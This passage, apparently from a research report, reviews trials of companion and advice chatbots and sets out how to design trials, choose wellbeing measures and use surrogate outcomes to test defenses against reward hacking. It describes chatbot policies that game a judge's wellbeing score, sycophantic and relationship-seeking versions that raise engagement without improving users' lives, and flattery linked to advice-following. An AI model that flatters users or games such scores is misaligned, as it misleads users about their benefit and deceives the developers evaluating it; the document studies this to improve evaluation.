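Kirk and colleagues interpret these results with a distinction from research on addiction. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. People usually want what they like, but they sometimes go on wanting things they enjoy less and less. Over the month, sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew in every group, and grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Participants also came to feel less understood by the chatbot. Much of the increase in sadness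 came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so the end of the study may partly explain it.

The same pattern appeared in some individuals. Kirk and colleagues found that 23.0% of participants came to like the chatbot less while wanting it more, which they call a signal of dependency forming. I don't find that figure alarming by itself, because the classification counts any rise or fall, however small. If liking and wanting were each equally likely to rise or fall, independently of each other, 25% of people would show the pattern by chance. The comparison between versions is more useful. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed the pattern.

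The researchers also measured attachment by what participants did. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the AI and finishing immediately. The pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time and earned nothing. After a month of conversations, 44% chose to say goodbye. These people also reported much more sadness about the end of the conversations than the rest (65.6 against 35.9 out of 100).

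Goodbyes were most common with the moderately relationship-seeking version ($\lambda$ = 0.5). They were also fairly common with the coldest version, so the averages for the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions did not differ significantly. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative toward it afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other versions. Some people may have said goodbye only to be polite.

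To check this, Kirk and colleagues offered the same choice in a second trial, in which 1,506 participants talked to the AI only once. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one conversation. Since 44% said goodbye after a month, this implies that roughly 28% did so after one conversation. But participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials, so the difference could have other causes.

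Moderate relationship-seeking also produced the most engagement and attachment, while the strongest level put people off. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was already at about 0.28 on this scale. Training such a model on engagement ratings would probably push it closer to the level that creates the most attachment, without improving users' health.

What people talked about mattered slightly more for their health than the chatbot's manner did. People who discussed personal matters for a month ended with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than those who discussed policy. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the personal group was no worse off and the policy group was better off. The paper reports the policy group's gain as 0.09 SD with an interval of 0.08 to 0.25, so one of these numbers is probably wrong. Kirk and colleagues conclude that emotional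 conversations may be a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm, although this again compares two separately recruited groups.

### Advice that passed a safety check

A chatbot can also look good by giving advice that experts would approve of. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) studied whether such advice helps. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In their trial, 2,302 UK adults each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The chatbot's instructions varied across eight groups, which discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. A ninth group discussed hobbies. About 95% returned two to three weeks later.

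To protect participants, the team built an automated grader of harmful advice. A language model first wrote about 6,700 examples, each pairing a user's message with advice at an intended level of harm from 0 (insignificant) to 4 (severe). Two experts rated each example independently using written rubrics. The experts included clinicians, career coaches and family counselors. If their ratings differed by more than one level, a third expert decided.

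The experts agreed poorly with each other. Cohen's kappa was 0.35 for medical advice, 0.25 for careers, 0.23 for relationships and 0.11 for mental health. Luettgau and colleagues therefore ignored ratings from the experts who agreed least with the others and removed 423 examples that remained in dispute. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on most of the rest.

On examples kept out of training, the grader identified the exact level of harm 70% of the time. A second version, which only had to decide whether advice was harmful (levels 3 and 4) or not (levels 0 and 1), was right 96% of the time. But that test left out level 2 and the disputed examples, so the 96% applies only to fairly clear cases. GPT-4o scored 93% on the same test without special training, which also suggests the cases were not very hard. Advice that supports a user a little too readily in cutting off her sister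 would probably fall in level 2 or among the disputed examples, and the grader's accuracy on such advice is unknown.

During the trial, the grader checked every reply, and the system replaced any flagged reply before the participant saw it. The researchers later read the flagged replies and concluded that 0.09% of all replies might have contained harmful advice. Without the safeguard, 22 people, or about 1%, would have received at least one such reply. These figures leave out any harmful replies that the grader missed. Even if it had missed half of them, the rate would be only 0.18%, which means plainly harmful advice was rare.

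At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Compliance stayed above 60% even when the advice had serious consequences. But compliance is weak evidence that the advice was good. In an exploratory analysis, people followed advice more often when the chatbot had flattered them more. This correlation is worrying, though it doesn't show that flattery made people follow the advice.

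The advice had no lasting benefit over a chat about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues combined participants' answers to health and wellbeing questionnaires into one score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, relative to their starting scores. At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (interval −0.07 to 0.04). Both groups gave similar answers when asked whether the advice had made them feel better. In every group, about 6–8% of participants developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, with no sign that the type of conversation mattered.

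Giving the chatbot personal information about the user helped slightly. It raised the share of users who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7% and raised wellbeing at the follow-up by 0.05, but the personalized groups still did no better than the hobby group.

People who followed advice improved more than those who didn't. The improvement was at least as large in the hobby group, so it isn't evidence that advice about personal problems works. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better later.

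The trial's main limit is that everyone talked to GPT-4o, so it compares two kinds of conversation and can't show what would have happened without any conversation. A single 20-minute chat may also be too little to change anyone's life, even if the advice is good.

### Loneliness and heavy use

Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, studied 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, the students either chatted with a chatbot, texted a randomly chosen fellow student or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. The chatbot followed principles from research on relationships and offered consistent support. A University of British Columbia announcement, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), reports that only the students who texted another person became less lonely. The chatbot did no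 better than the journal.

Li told 404 Media, a technology news site, that people do feel less lonely when researchers ask them right after talking to a chatbot. A judge that read those conversations would probably have detected the same relief and scored Sam highly. But the trial was small, with roughly 100 people in each group if the groups were equal, so the researchers could have missed a modest benefit from the chatbot. A fellow student can also become a friend outside the texts, an advantage that a chatbot can't match by changing its wording.

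In a larger four-week trial, researchers assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these, even though the conversations differed. However, participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever their condition.

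The second result doesn't show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes, because people weren't randomly assigned to heavy or light use. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 users are having a bad month. They average 60 out of 100 on a loneliness scale and use the chatbot for 30 minutes a day. The other 700 average 40 and use it for 10 minutes. Heavy users are 20 points lonelier than light users even if the chatbot has no effect. It could even be helping the heavy users, if they would have averaged 65 without it.

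Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start solves only part of the problem. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and use the chatbot more in the third. The adjustment can't remove this effect because the breakup happened after starting loneliness was measured.

Studies that follow people for longer have the same difficulty. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a survey of 2,000 adults, who were asked about chatbot use and loneliness four times over a year. Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who also worked on the trial with students, ran the survey. Folk told 404 Media that the relationship between chatbot use and loneliness ran in both directions, which suggests a feedback loop, but cautioned that other changes in people's lives could increase both.

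If a defended policy reduces the time people spend with the chatbot, the association between heavier use and worse wellbeing doesn't prove that they are better off. A developer also can't treat longer use as a sign of benefit, because the heaviest users may be the people who are doing worst.

### Ratings that rise with familiarity

People's opinions of a chatbot can also change even when the chatbot stays the same. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. One group's chatbot had no personal information, a second group's received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third group's used answers from a long survey they had filled in beforehand.

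In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session and rated it more competent and useful. The ratings rose at about the same rate in each group, so repeated use seems to matter more here than personalization. If the researchers had tested only the chatbot with memory, they might have credited the memory for the whole rise. A developer comparing two policies should compare ratings after the same number of sessions, or the policy that people have used for longer will have an advantage.

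Participants' own reports also did not capture a change in their behavior. Those whose chatbot had a memory did not describe their conversations as more intimate than other participants did. But when Akbulut and colleagues counted disclosures in the transcripts, the number rose faster in the memory group. This analysis was exploratory and needs to be repeated.

The trial didn't measure general wellbeing, and its only outcome that bears on users' lives is how comfortable they felt asking other people for advice. After five days, that comfort had fallen among people with no personalization or with the memory version, but not among those with the survey version. This fits with the drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found. However, every group used a chatbot, so the study can't establish that talking to one caused the decline.

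### Which version a conversation score would choose

We can apply the earlier equation for comparing two policies to the trial by Kirk and colleagues by treating the engagement rating as the judge's score and emotional health as the true benefit. The relationship-seeking versions scored 7.4 points higher on engagement but almost no higher on emotional health, so nearly all of their lead in the judge's score is bias. A hedonist could fairly count an enjoyable conversation as a benefit in itself, and these versions did lift people's mood by 2.5 points, but the lift faded over the month.

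In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the chatbot version that users rated highest did worse on one outcome, users' satisfaction with their social lives. A defense that turned the sycophantic version into the neutral one would have lowered every score based on how users felt about the conversation, so a developer who relied on those scores would have rejected the defense.

Asking users a different question is not a reliable fix. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, helpfulness looks like a better question than engagement, because participants rated the warm and cold versions as equally helpful and their health did not differ either. But in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, participants rated the sycophantic version as more helpful too.

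An AI judge might do better than the users did. If instructed to penalize flattery, it would probably have ranked the neutral version above the sycophantic one, which matches the result for social satisfaction. The trials therefore don't show that every score based on a conversation fails. They are good evidence against scores that reward warmth, a lifted mood or the feeling of being understood, which rubrics for emotional support tend to list. Luettgau and colleagues' grader checked for harm instead, but nearly every reply passed, and people still gained no more than they did from a chat about hobbies. A low rate of harmful advice is worth having, but it doesn't show that users benefit.

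The participants were mostly paid volunteers from the general population, who talked on a schedule to models that are now old. Someone who turns to a current chatbot in a crisis may respond quite differently. The researchers also designed the versions to differ, so they were probably further apart than two policies in a real comparison would be. Even so, the difference in social satisfaction between the sycophantic and neutral versions was only 0.20 SD. A defense that only removes some of a policy's flattery will probably have a smaller effect.

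## Designing a trial that compares a defended model with an undefended one

When the expected effect is this small, a minor design flaw can hide it or produce a false effect just as large, so the developer should settle the main design choices in writing before anyone enrolls.

### Which versions to compare

The trial needs at least two arms (groups of participants), one using the undefended policy and one using the defended policy. Participants should not know which policy they are using. Two more arms make the result much easier to interpret. One uses the starting model, before any training against the judge, and the other has no chatbot. The table gives an invented example in which average wellbeing ends at 60 with the undefended policy, 62 with the defended policy, 63 with the starting model and 61 with no chatbot.

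| Comparison | Difference (invented) | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Defended minus undefended | +2 | Effect of the defense |
| Undefended minus starting model | −3 | Effect of training against the judge without a defense |
| Defended minus starting model | −1 | Whether training with the defense is better than not training |
| Defended minus no chatbot | +1 | Whether using the chatbot helps at all |

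The defense works in this example, but a developer who ran only the first two arms would release the defended policy without learning that the starting model is better for users. Including the starting model also helps explain a null result. If the undefended policy leaves people no worse off than the starting model does, the defense may have had no harm to prevent.

People without a chatbot should fill in the same questionnaires on the same days as everyone else, because repeatedly answering questions about their mood may change how people answer. They also know they have no chatbot, which may affect what they expect and report. Asking them to write a daily journal entry, as Li and colleagues did with students, reduces this difference between the groups.

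The result will also depend on which checkpoints the developer compares. With rubric dropout, for example, the largest defended and undefended medical models differed mainly late in training. Comparing the policies at the same step isn't always fair. If a defense merely slows training down, the defended policy at step 400 may resemble the undefended one at step 200, and stopping the undefended run early would have worked just as well. The main comparison should therefore use the two checkpoints that the developer would release, chosen by a rule that doesn't use the trial's results. A second comparison at the final step would show how well the defense protects a developer who trains for too long.

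Training is partly random, so a trial with one training run per arm compares two models rather than two methods. Suppose runs of the same method differ in their effect on wellbeing with a standard deviation of 0.05 SD. With one run per arm, the 95% interval for the defense's effect will extend at least 0.14 SD on either side of the estimate, however many people take part. Splitting each arm's participants among four runs reduces that minimum to 0.07 SD.

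Even a good trial won't show which trait of a policy caused a difference in outcomes. When Kirk and colleagues steered their model toward relationship-seeking, its score on sycophancy tests also rose, from 36.9% at the coldest setting they tested to 88.6% at the warmest. A defense may likewise change a policy's warmth, length and frankness at once.

### Choosing the questionnaires

The World Health Organization-Five Well-Being Index (WHO-5) is a good candidate for the main outcome. People rate how often five positive statements applied to them over the past 14 days, and the total runs from 0 to 100. *Psychometric evaluation and updated community norms of the WHO-5 well-being index* (Kliem, Lohmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 67.6 and a standard deviation of 23.0 in a representative sample of 2,515 people in Germany. Internal consistency, which is how closely answers to the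 different questions agree, was about 0.94, where 1 is perfect. People with higher scores reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Because of the 14-day window, a survey one week into the trial would partly measure the week before the trial began.

The Patient Health Questionnaire-4 (PHQ-4) asks two questions about depression and two about anxiety over the past two weeks. Adzrago, Walker and Williams (2024), in *Reliability and validity of the Patient Health Questionnaire-4 scale and its subscales*, found an internal consistency of 0.92 among 5,140 US adults. The adults' average symptom score was only 3.3 out of 12, so many people have little room to improve, and the scale is probably better at detecting harm than benefit.

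The usual measure of loneliness is the UCLA Loneliness Scale. The full version has 20 questions, such as how often a person lacks companionship, and there are shorter versions with eight and three. The questions don't specify a time period. *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)* (1996) reports an internal consistency of 0.89 to 0.94 and a correlation of 0.73 between people's scores a year apart. *Psychometric Evaluation of Three Versions of the UCLA Loneliness Scale* found that all three versions performed similarly, but it studied only sexual minority men in Taiwan.

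Two other scales describe a person's life more broadly. In the Satisfaction with Life Scale, people rate their agreement with five statements from 1 to 7, and again the statements don't specify a period. Internal consistency is usually between 0.79 and 0.89, according to *Validation of Subjective Well-Being Measures Using Item Response Theory*. Retest correlations vary more. *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures* (Krueger and Schkade, 2007) lists studies that found 0.83 after two weeks, 0.82 after two months and 0.50 after ten weeks. A month of better conversations is unlikely to change anyone's rating of one of the statements, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing".

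The PERMA Profiler has 23 questions, each answered from 0 to 10, mostly about positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Many of the questions concern how people feel "in general". Butler and Kern (2016), in *The PERMA-Profiler*, report retest correlations from 0.51, for engagement over 12 weeks, to 0.90, for relationships over two weeks. When they published the scale, they had not tested whether interventions change its scores. Anderson and colleagues recommend this scale too, but in a trial of a month or two the WHO-5 is more likely to detect a change.

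Butler and Kern advise against merging the five PERMA domains into one score. A developer who used all these scales would therefore have nine outcomes. If the defense had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 37% chance that at least one showed a significant difference. The developer should name one main outcome in advance or combine several, as Kirk and colleagues did when they reduced 23 questions from four scales to two scores.

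Krueger and Schkade cite research in which finding a dime just before a survey affected people's reported life satisfaction. A flattering conversation could easily do the same, so participants should answer wellbeing questions before that day's conversation and outside the chat window.

### Measures that depend less on self-report

Participants' behavior can help check their answers, as the unpaid goodbyes did in Kirk and colleagues' trial. A trial of a defense could let people choose between ten more minutes with the chatbot and ten minutes writing to a friend, with the same pay for both. These choices would still need interpretation, because someone who picks the chatbot may be dependent on it or may have no one to write to that day.

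A friend or relative who doesn't know which version the participant used can also report how the participant seems to be doing. This works best for things others can see, such as whether the participant has become more withdrawn. The participant should name this person at the start, because a chatbot might later influence the choice. In the earlier example of the woman who stopped answering her sister's calls, the sister would be well informed but hardly neutral.

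Progress on personal goals may be the measure closest to what people want from advice. Before the trial, each participant writes down a goal and describes what partial and full success would look like. The woman might write that she wants to decide by the end of the month whether to see her sister. A rater who doesn't know which arm of the trial she was in later compares what happened with that description. The developer should also ask whether she still wants the goal, because giving up a bad goal can be a good result. But a chatbot can also talk people out of good goals, so the developer should report abandoned goals separately rather than count them as successes.

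### How many people the trial needs

The number of people needed in each arm is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from requiring 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

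Measuring the outcome before the trial makes the estimate more precise, because the analysis can then adjust for people's initial differences. If the earlier and later scores correlate at $r$, the required number of participants falls to $1 - r^2$ of the original, which is 51% when $r$ is 0.7.

| Effect | WHO-5 points | People per arm | With a baseline, $r$ = 0.5 | With a baseline, $r$ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
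| 0.20 SD | 4.6 | 390 | 290 | 200 |
| 0.10 SD | 2.3 | 1,570 | 1,180 | 800 |
| 0.05 SD | 1.1 | 6,280 | 4,710 | 3,200 |

A correlation of 0.7 is realistic for a scale with several questions over a month or so, but optimistic for a single question. When Krueger and Schkade asked 229 women how satisfied they were with their lives, their answers two weeks apart correlated at only 0.59. Asking twice before the trial and averaging the answers would raise the correlation to about 0.66 if the errors are random, so the trial would need fewer participants for little extra effort.

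Choosing which effect size to plan for is harder. Social satisfaction differed by 0.20 SD between users of the sycophantic and neutral chatbots. If a defense reduces flattery by half the difference between those chatbots, and the effect shrinks in proportion, 0.10 SD is a reasonable guess for outcomes closely tied to flattery. For the WHO-5, an effect of 0.05 SD or less seems more likely, because general wellbeing depends on much more than a chatbot, and even Kirk and colleagues' contrasting versions produced no detectable difference in emotional health.

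An average gain of 1.1 points could include clinically relevant changes for some users. *A New Mental Health Mobile App for Well-Being and Stress Reduction* gives 10 points as the threshold for such a change, which applies to each person rather than to the average. The average would be 1.1 if one user in nine gained 10 points and the rest gained nothing.

Choosing the right participants can reduce the required sample size more than any statistical adjustment. If the defense helps only people who bring personal troubles to the chatbot, and they make up a quarter of the sample, an effect of 0.20 SD in that group becomes 0.05 SD overall. The trial would then need 16 times as many people as one that enrolled only that group.

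### What a null result can rule out

A trial that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the defense has no effect. If the trial had 80% power to detect an effect of $d$ and the measured difference is exactly zero, the 95% interval runs from about $-0.7d$ to $0.7d$. A trial designed to detect an effect of 0.20 SD therefore can't rule out a benefit or harm of up to 0.14 SD, which is larger than the likely effect of most defenses.

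To claim that two policies are about equally good, the developer needs an equivalence test, which requires a margin, the largest difference too small to matter. The policies count as equivalent if the whole 90% interval for their difference lies within the margin on both sides. Kirk and colleagues' interval of −0.05 to 0.05 SD for emotional health would pass with a margin of 0.10 SD. If the true difference is zero and the baseline correlation is 0.7, an equivalence test with that margin needs about 870 people per arm for 80% power.

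A non-inferiority test is a one-sided test of whether the defended policy is worse than the undefended one by more than the margin. It suits a defense whose main benefit lies elsewhere, such as preventing rare delusions, when the developer needs to know that the defense doesn't make ordinary users worse off. With the same margin and assumptions, the test needs about 800 people per arm.

Both tests depend heavily on the margin, so the developer must set it before seeing any results. The 10-point threshold for the WHO-5 would be a poor choice because a defended policy could lower the scores of 40% of its users by 10 points each, for an average loss of 4 points, and still count as equivalent.

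Careless trials also make equivalence easier to claim. If participants barely use their chatbots, the arms will look alike even if the policies differ. A claim of equivalence should therefore come with evidence that participants talked with their chatbots and that the two policies behaved differently in those conversations.

### How such trials go wrong

Unequal dropout can make a defense look better than it is. Suppose a fifth of the people in each arm are struggling and score 40 on the WHO-5, while the rest score 65, for an average of 60. Half of the struggling users in the defended arm find the model too blunt and leave the trial. The remaining users in that arm average 62.2, so the defense appears to have raised wellbeing by about 0.10 SD when it has only driven people away. The developer should compare both the dropout rates and the starting scores of those who left, since different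 kinds of people can leave each arm at the same rate. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 91% of those who began the conversations reached the final session, with no difference between arms. Paying people to complete the last survey even if they have stopped using the chatbot would help, and the developer should analyze them as part of their original arm.

**Learning to report improvement.** A policy that has learned to draw out statements of improvement may also change how people fill in questionnaires. If the chatbot asks every evening what has gone better, its users get a month's practice at describing their lives favorably. Their questionnaire scores then reflect bias as well as benefit, as a judge's scores do. Luettgau and colleagues raise the related concern that people who say they followed the advice may report feeling better because they believe the study expects it. A rise in self-reported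 wellbeing with no matching change in behavior, friends' reports or progress on goals is a warning sign.

A trial can easily miss rare severe harm. If the undefended policy seriously harms one user in 1,000, an arm of 800 people has a 45% chance of containing no case. Detecting an increase from 0.1% to 0.3% would take about 7,800 people per arm. Less extreme harm is easier to study. Luettgau and colleagues counted people whose score on either half of the PHQ-4 (each scored from 0 to 6) worsened by at least 2 points. About 1,350 people per arm would be enough to detect an increase in such cases from 7% to 10%. Some people's scores will worsen that much through chance variation in their answers, so only the difference between arms is informative. For the rarest harms, targeted tests and reports from ordinary use will be more informative than a trial.

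A short trial can miss effects that appear only after repeated use. After a month, users of Kirk and colleagues' relationship-seeking versions were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, but a single conversation had no significant effect on this inclination. The developer should measure outcomes at least three times, including once some weeks after access ends. If the gap between the arms is still growing at the last measurement, the trial was too short to estimate the final effect.

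Luettgau and colleagues tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o and published their results in November 2025. A developer can run its own trial faster, but the tested model may still be obsolete by the end. The result is then useful only if the defense works the same way on the next model. Anderson and colleagues recommend repeating wellbeing evaluations after major updates. Repeating the full trial each time would be impractical, but a developer could keep a standing group of volunteers and randomly assign some to each new version.

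### Consent, safety and privacy

This trial deliberately gives some people an undefended policy that its developer suspects of gaming a wellbeing score. The trial is easiest to justify when the developer doesn't know which policy is better for people, or when the undefended policy is already in public use. If earlier tests have shown that the undefended policy encourages self-harm or delusions, the developer should not give it to anyone just to measure the damage.

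Before participants consent, researchers should tell them that some versions may flatter them or give poor advice, but not which version they will get. The warning may make everyone more skeptical and shrink the difference between arms, but hiding the main risk would be worse. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to end a conversation and alert the researchers, weekly educational material, and a full explanation at the end. Participants used the button only for technical problems.

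Safety measures can also remove what the trial is meant to study. If both arms have a filter for harmful replies, like the one Luettgau and colleagues used, the trial compares two filtered policies, and a defense that mainly prevents dangerous replies may appear useless. The developer should keep the filter anyway and report how often it intervened in each arm. Excluding people at high risk is a similar trade-off, because the results then don't apply to the users who could suffer most.

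An independent committee should be able to see the results by arm and stop the trial. It should require stronger evidence to declare success than to stop for harm, because checking for a significant benefit five times, each time at the 5% level, raises the chance of a false positive to about 14%. Participants also need individual protection, such as prompt contact from a clinician if their answers suggest a crisis, regardless of the average results.

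People share a lot with chatbots, and participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial rated their comfort with sharing personal thoughts at 68 out of 100 on average. The researchers should store transcripts separately from names, let participants delete them, and give the company's product and training teams no access without separate permission. Transcripts also describe people who never agreed to take part, such as the sister in the example, so the researchers should remove identifying details before raters read them.

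### Whether trials are too slow to be useful

Anderson and colleagues consider the objection that long-term wellbeing is too noisy and too private to serve as a training target. Follow-up answers may be sparse and biased, and collecting them on a large scale could turn into surveillance. Collecting them is also slow. A judge can score thousands of replies in the time a participant takes to fill in one questionnaire, and a month-long trial gives only one estimate for each comparison.

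They reply that developers already train on quick substitutes such as engagement, which also shape people's lives but which nobody checks against long-term outcomes. They propose opt-in follow-ups that collect as little data as possible, used first for evaluation and only later, if they prove valid, for training. This answers the objection fairly well, because a trial doesn't have to guide every update. It can test a defense once before the developer adopts it widely, and show whether early signals that are easier to collect can be trusted.

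Money is probably not the main obstacle. Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour. At that rate, a trial with four arms of 800 people, each taking part for five hours, would cost about £192,000 in basic pay. A large AI company could afford that.

The objection is strongest for very small effects. Detecting a difference of 0.02 SD would take about 20,000 people per arm even with a good baseline measure, and a slight imbalance in dropout could still produce a false effect of that size. A developer who expects so small a difference in average wellbeing would do better to compare the policies on severe harms and use the trial only to rule out a meaningful loss for everyone else.

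## Using early signals in place of long-term outcomes

A developer can't run a month-long trial for every change, so most decisions will have to rely on measures available the same day, such as a judge's score or the rating a user gives at the end of a chat. Medical researchers use the term "surrogate outcome" for an early or cheap measure that replaces a later one, and they have learned from experience that a plausible surrogate can be badly misleading.

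### Drugs that improved the surrogate and raised deaths

People who often have premature heartbeats after a heart attack have a higher risk of sudden death, so doctors had reason to hope that drugs that suppress these beats would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested three such drugs. Doctors first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and recorded their heartbeats. The main trial included only the 1,727 patients whose premature beats the drugs had suppressed, and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. The treatment had therefore already succeeded in all of them as measured by the surrogate, suppression of premature beats.

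The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of ten months of follow-up. Of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on either drug and 26 among 743 on placebo. Premature beats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them, but the drugs also harmed patients in some way that counting premature beats could not detect.

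### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate would need to be safe to use. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, he wanted a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate to be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome as well. If $W$ is the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $Y$ the true outcome, the main condition is

$$P(Y \mid S, W) = P(Y \mid S)$$

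A surrogate must predict the outcome, and once we know a person's surrogate value, also knowing their treatment should not improve the prediction. Premature heartbeats, the surrogate in CAST, met the first requirement but not the second. Suppressing them should have lowered the risk of death, yet patients on the drugs died more than twice as often as those not on them. The drugs therefore affected the risk of death in a way that premature beats did not reflect.

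Suppose a judge gives an 8 to one user's conversation with the undefended policy and to another user's conversation with the defended policy. Prentice's criterion requires users with the same score to fare equally well later, on average, whichever policy they talked to. In the running example, if the defense works, bias adds 2.2 points to the undefended policy's scores and 0.7 to the defended policy's, so the first conversation did about 5.8 points of good and the second about 7.3. Reward hacking violates the criterion because it changes how much benefit a given score represents.

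Few surrogates fully satisfy the criterion, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard. The criterion is still useful because it prompts the developer to ask how a change to the model could affect users without affecting the score.

### Combining several early measures

Several surrogates together may capture effects that any one of them would miss. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine them. Their method uses two groups of people. For the first group, researchers know both the early measures and the late outcome, and they fit a model that predicts one from the other. The second group is in a randomized experiment, and only its early measures are available so far. The researchers use the model to predict each participant's late outcome, then compare the average prediction in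 the two arms. With a linear model, this gives

$$\text{estimated effect} = \sum_k \gamma_k \left( \bar{S}_{k,1} - \bar{S}_{k,0} \right)$$

where $\gamma_k$ is the model's weight for early measure $k$, and the bracket is the difference between the treated and untreated arms on that measure.

The estimate is reliable if three assumptions hold. First, the experiment must assign people at random, or in a way that the analysis can fully adjust for. Second, the early measures must jointly satisfy Prentice's criterion. Third, they must predict the outcome the same way in both groups, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. Researchers cannot detect a failure of the second or third assumption from the two groups' data, because they don't know both the treatment and the late outcome for anyone.

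Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training program from the 1980s, for which they had nine years of records. In Riverside, California, the program raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. They hid Riverside's later results and built an index from records of employment, earnings and welfare payments in three other places. With the first six quarters of data, the index predicted a gain of 6.1 points. The program's average effect in those six quarters was 11.7 points, so a researcher who assumed that the early effect would last would have overestimated the nine-year average by more than 80%.

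The conditions were favorable, however, because early employment is closely related to later employment and the nine-year average includes the first six quarters. A judge's score is much less closely related to how someone feels a month later. The comparability assumption also failed a statistical test, although the prediction was still accurate. Without Prentice's criterion, the six quarters of data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. The prediction therefore depended mostly on assuming that criterion, and only the nine-year records could show that the assumption was roughly right.

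### A good correlate that misleads

Suppose that users whose end-of-chat rating is 1 SD higher also have 0.3 SD higher wellbeing a month later. A training change raises ratings by 0.5 SD, so the developer predicts a gain in wellbeing of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 SD. But the new replies are so soothing that users stop phoning their friends, which directly lowers their wellbeing by 0.2 SD. The actual change is

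$$0.3 \times 0.5 - 0.2 = -0.05 \text{ SD}$$

The developer would release a harmful change on the strength of a real correlation. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

The calculation also favors the rating because it assumes that better conversations cause the whole difference in later wellbeing. Cheerful people probably rate chats more highly and feel better a month later. If that accounts for half of the association, the actual change is 0.15 × 0.5 − 0.2, or about −0.13 SD. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this kind of confounding leads to overestimates even when the early measures capture every way the treatment works.

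A second early measure could correct the prediction. Suppose the training change raises the rating by 0.5 SD but lowers users' contact with friends over the next three days by 0.4 SD. If the index gives the rating a weight of 0.3 and contact with friends a weight of 0.5, it predicts a change of 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.05 SD, which is correct. But the developer has to suspect this harm in advance and ask users about their contact with friends.

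### Engagement and later judgments on social media

Recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or videos people see, provide the most evidence on how early signals behave at scale. Most large platforms rank items mainly by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes and viewing time. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study that asked 806 Twitter users whether they wanted to see tweets like those the platform had picked for them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects results from platforms including Facebook and YouTube. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-month experiment with 9,386 people that used a browser extension to test five alternative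 rankings, which promoted constructive posts or reliable news.

| Change | Effect on engagement | Later or considered measure |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter ranks tweets by predicted engagement instead of date (Milli and colleagues) | More time on the platform | Users want the selected tweets slightly more overall (0.06 SD), but the political ones less (−0.18 SD) |
| Facebook removes some quality scores from its ranking (Cunningham and colleagues) | Posts shown up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity lower after two years |
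| YouTube demotes "trashy" videos (Cunningham and colleagues) | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in a comparison group after three months |
| Alternative rankings on X (formerly Twitter), Facebook and Reddit (Stray and colleagues) | Daily use up 0.32 minutes on X, down 0.37 on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit | Slightly fewer positive experiences; no detectable effect on wellbeing |

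A team that judged the Facebook and YouTube changes by their first month would have made the wrong decision both times, even if it cared only about activity. The experiment by Stray and colleagues measured wellbeing itself, which did not detectably change even though use rose on one platform and fell on two.

Users' considered answers can mislead too. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by what users said they wanted, the selection became less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from users' political opponents. A chatbot trained on what users say they want could learn to leave out what they would rather not hear.

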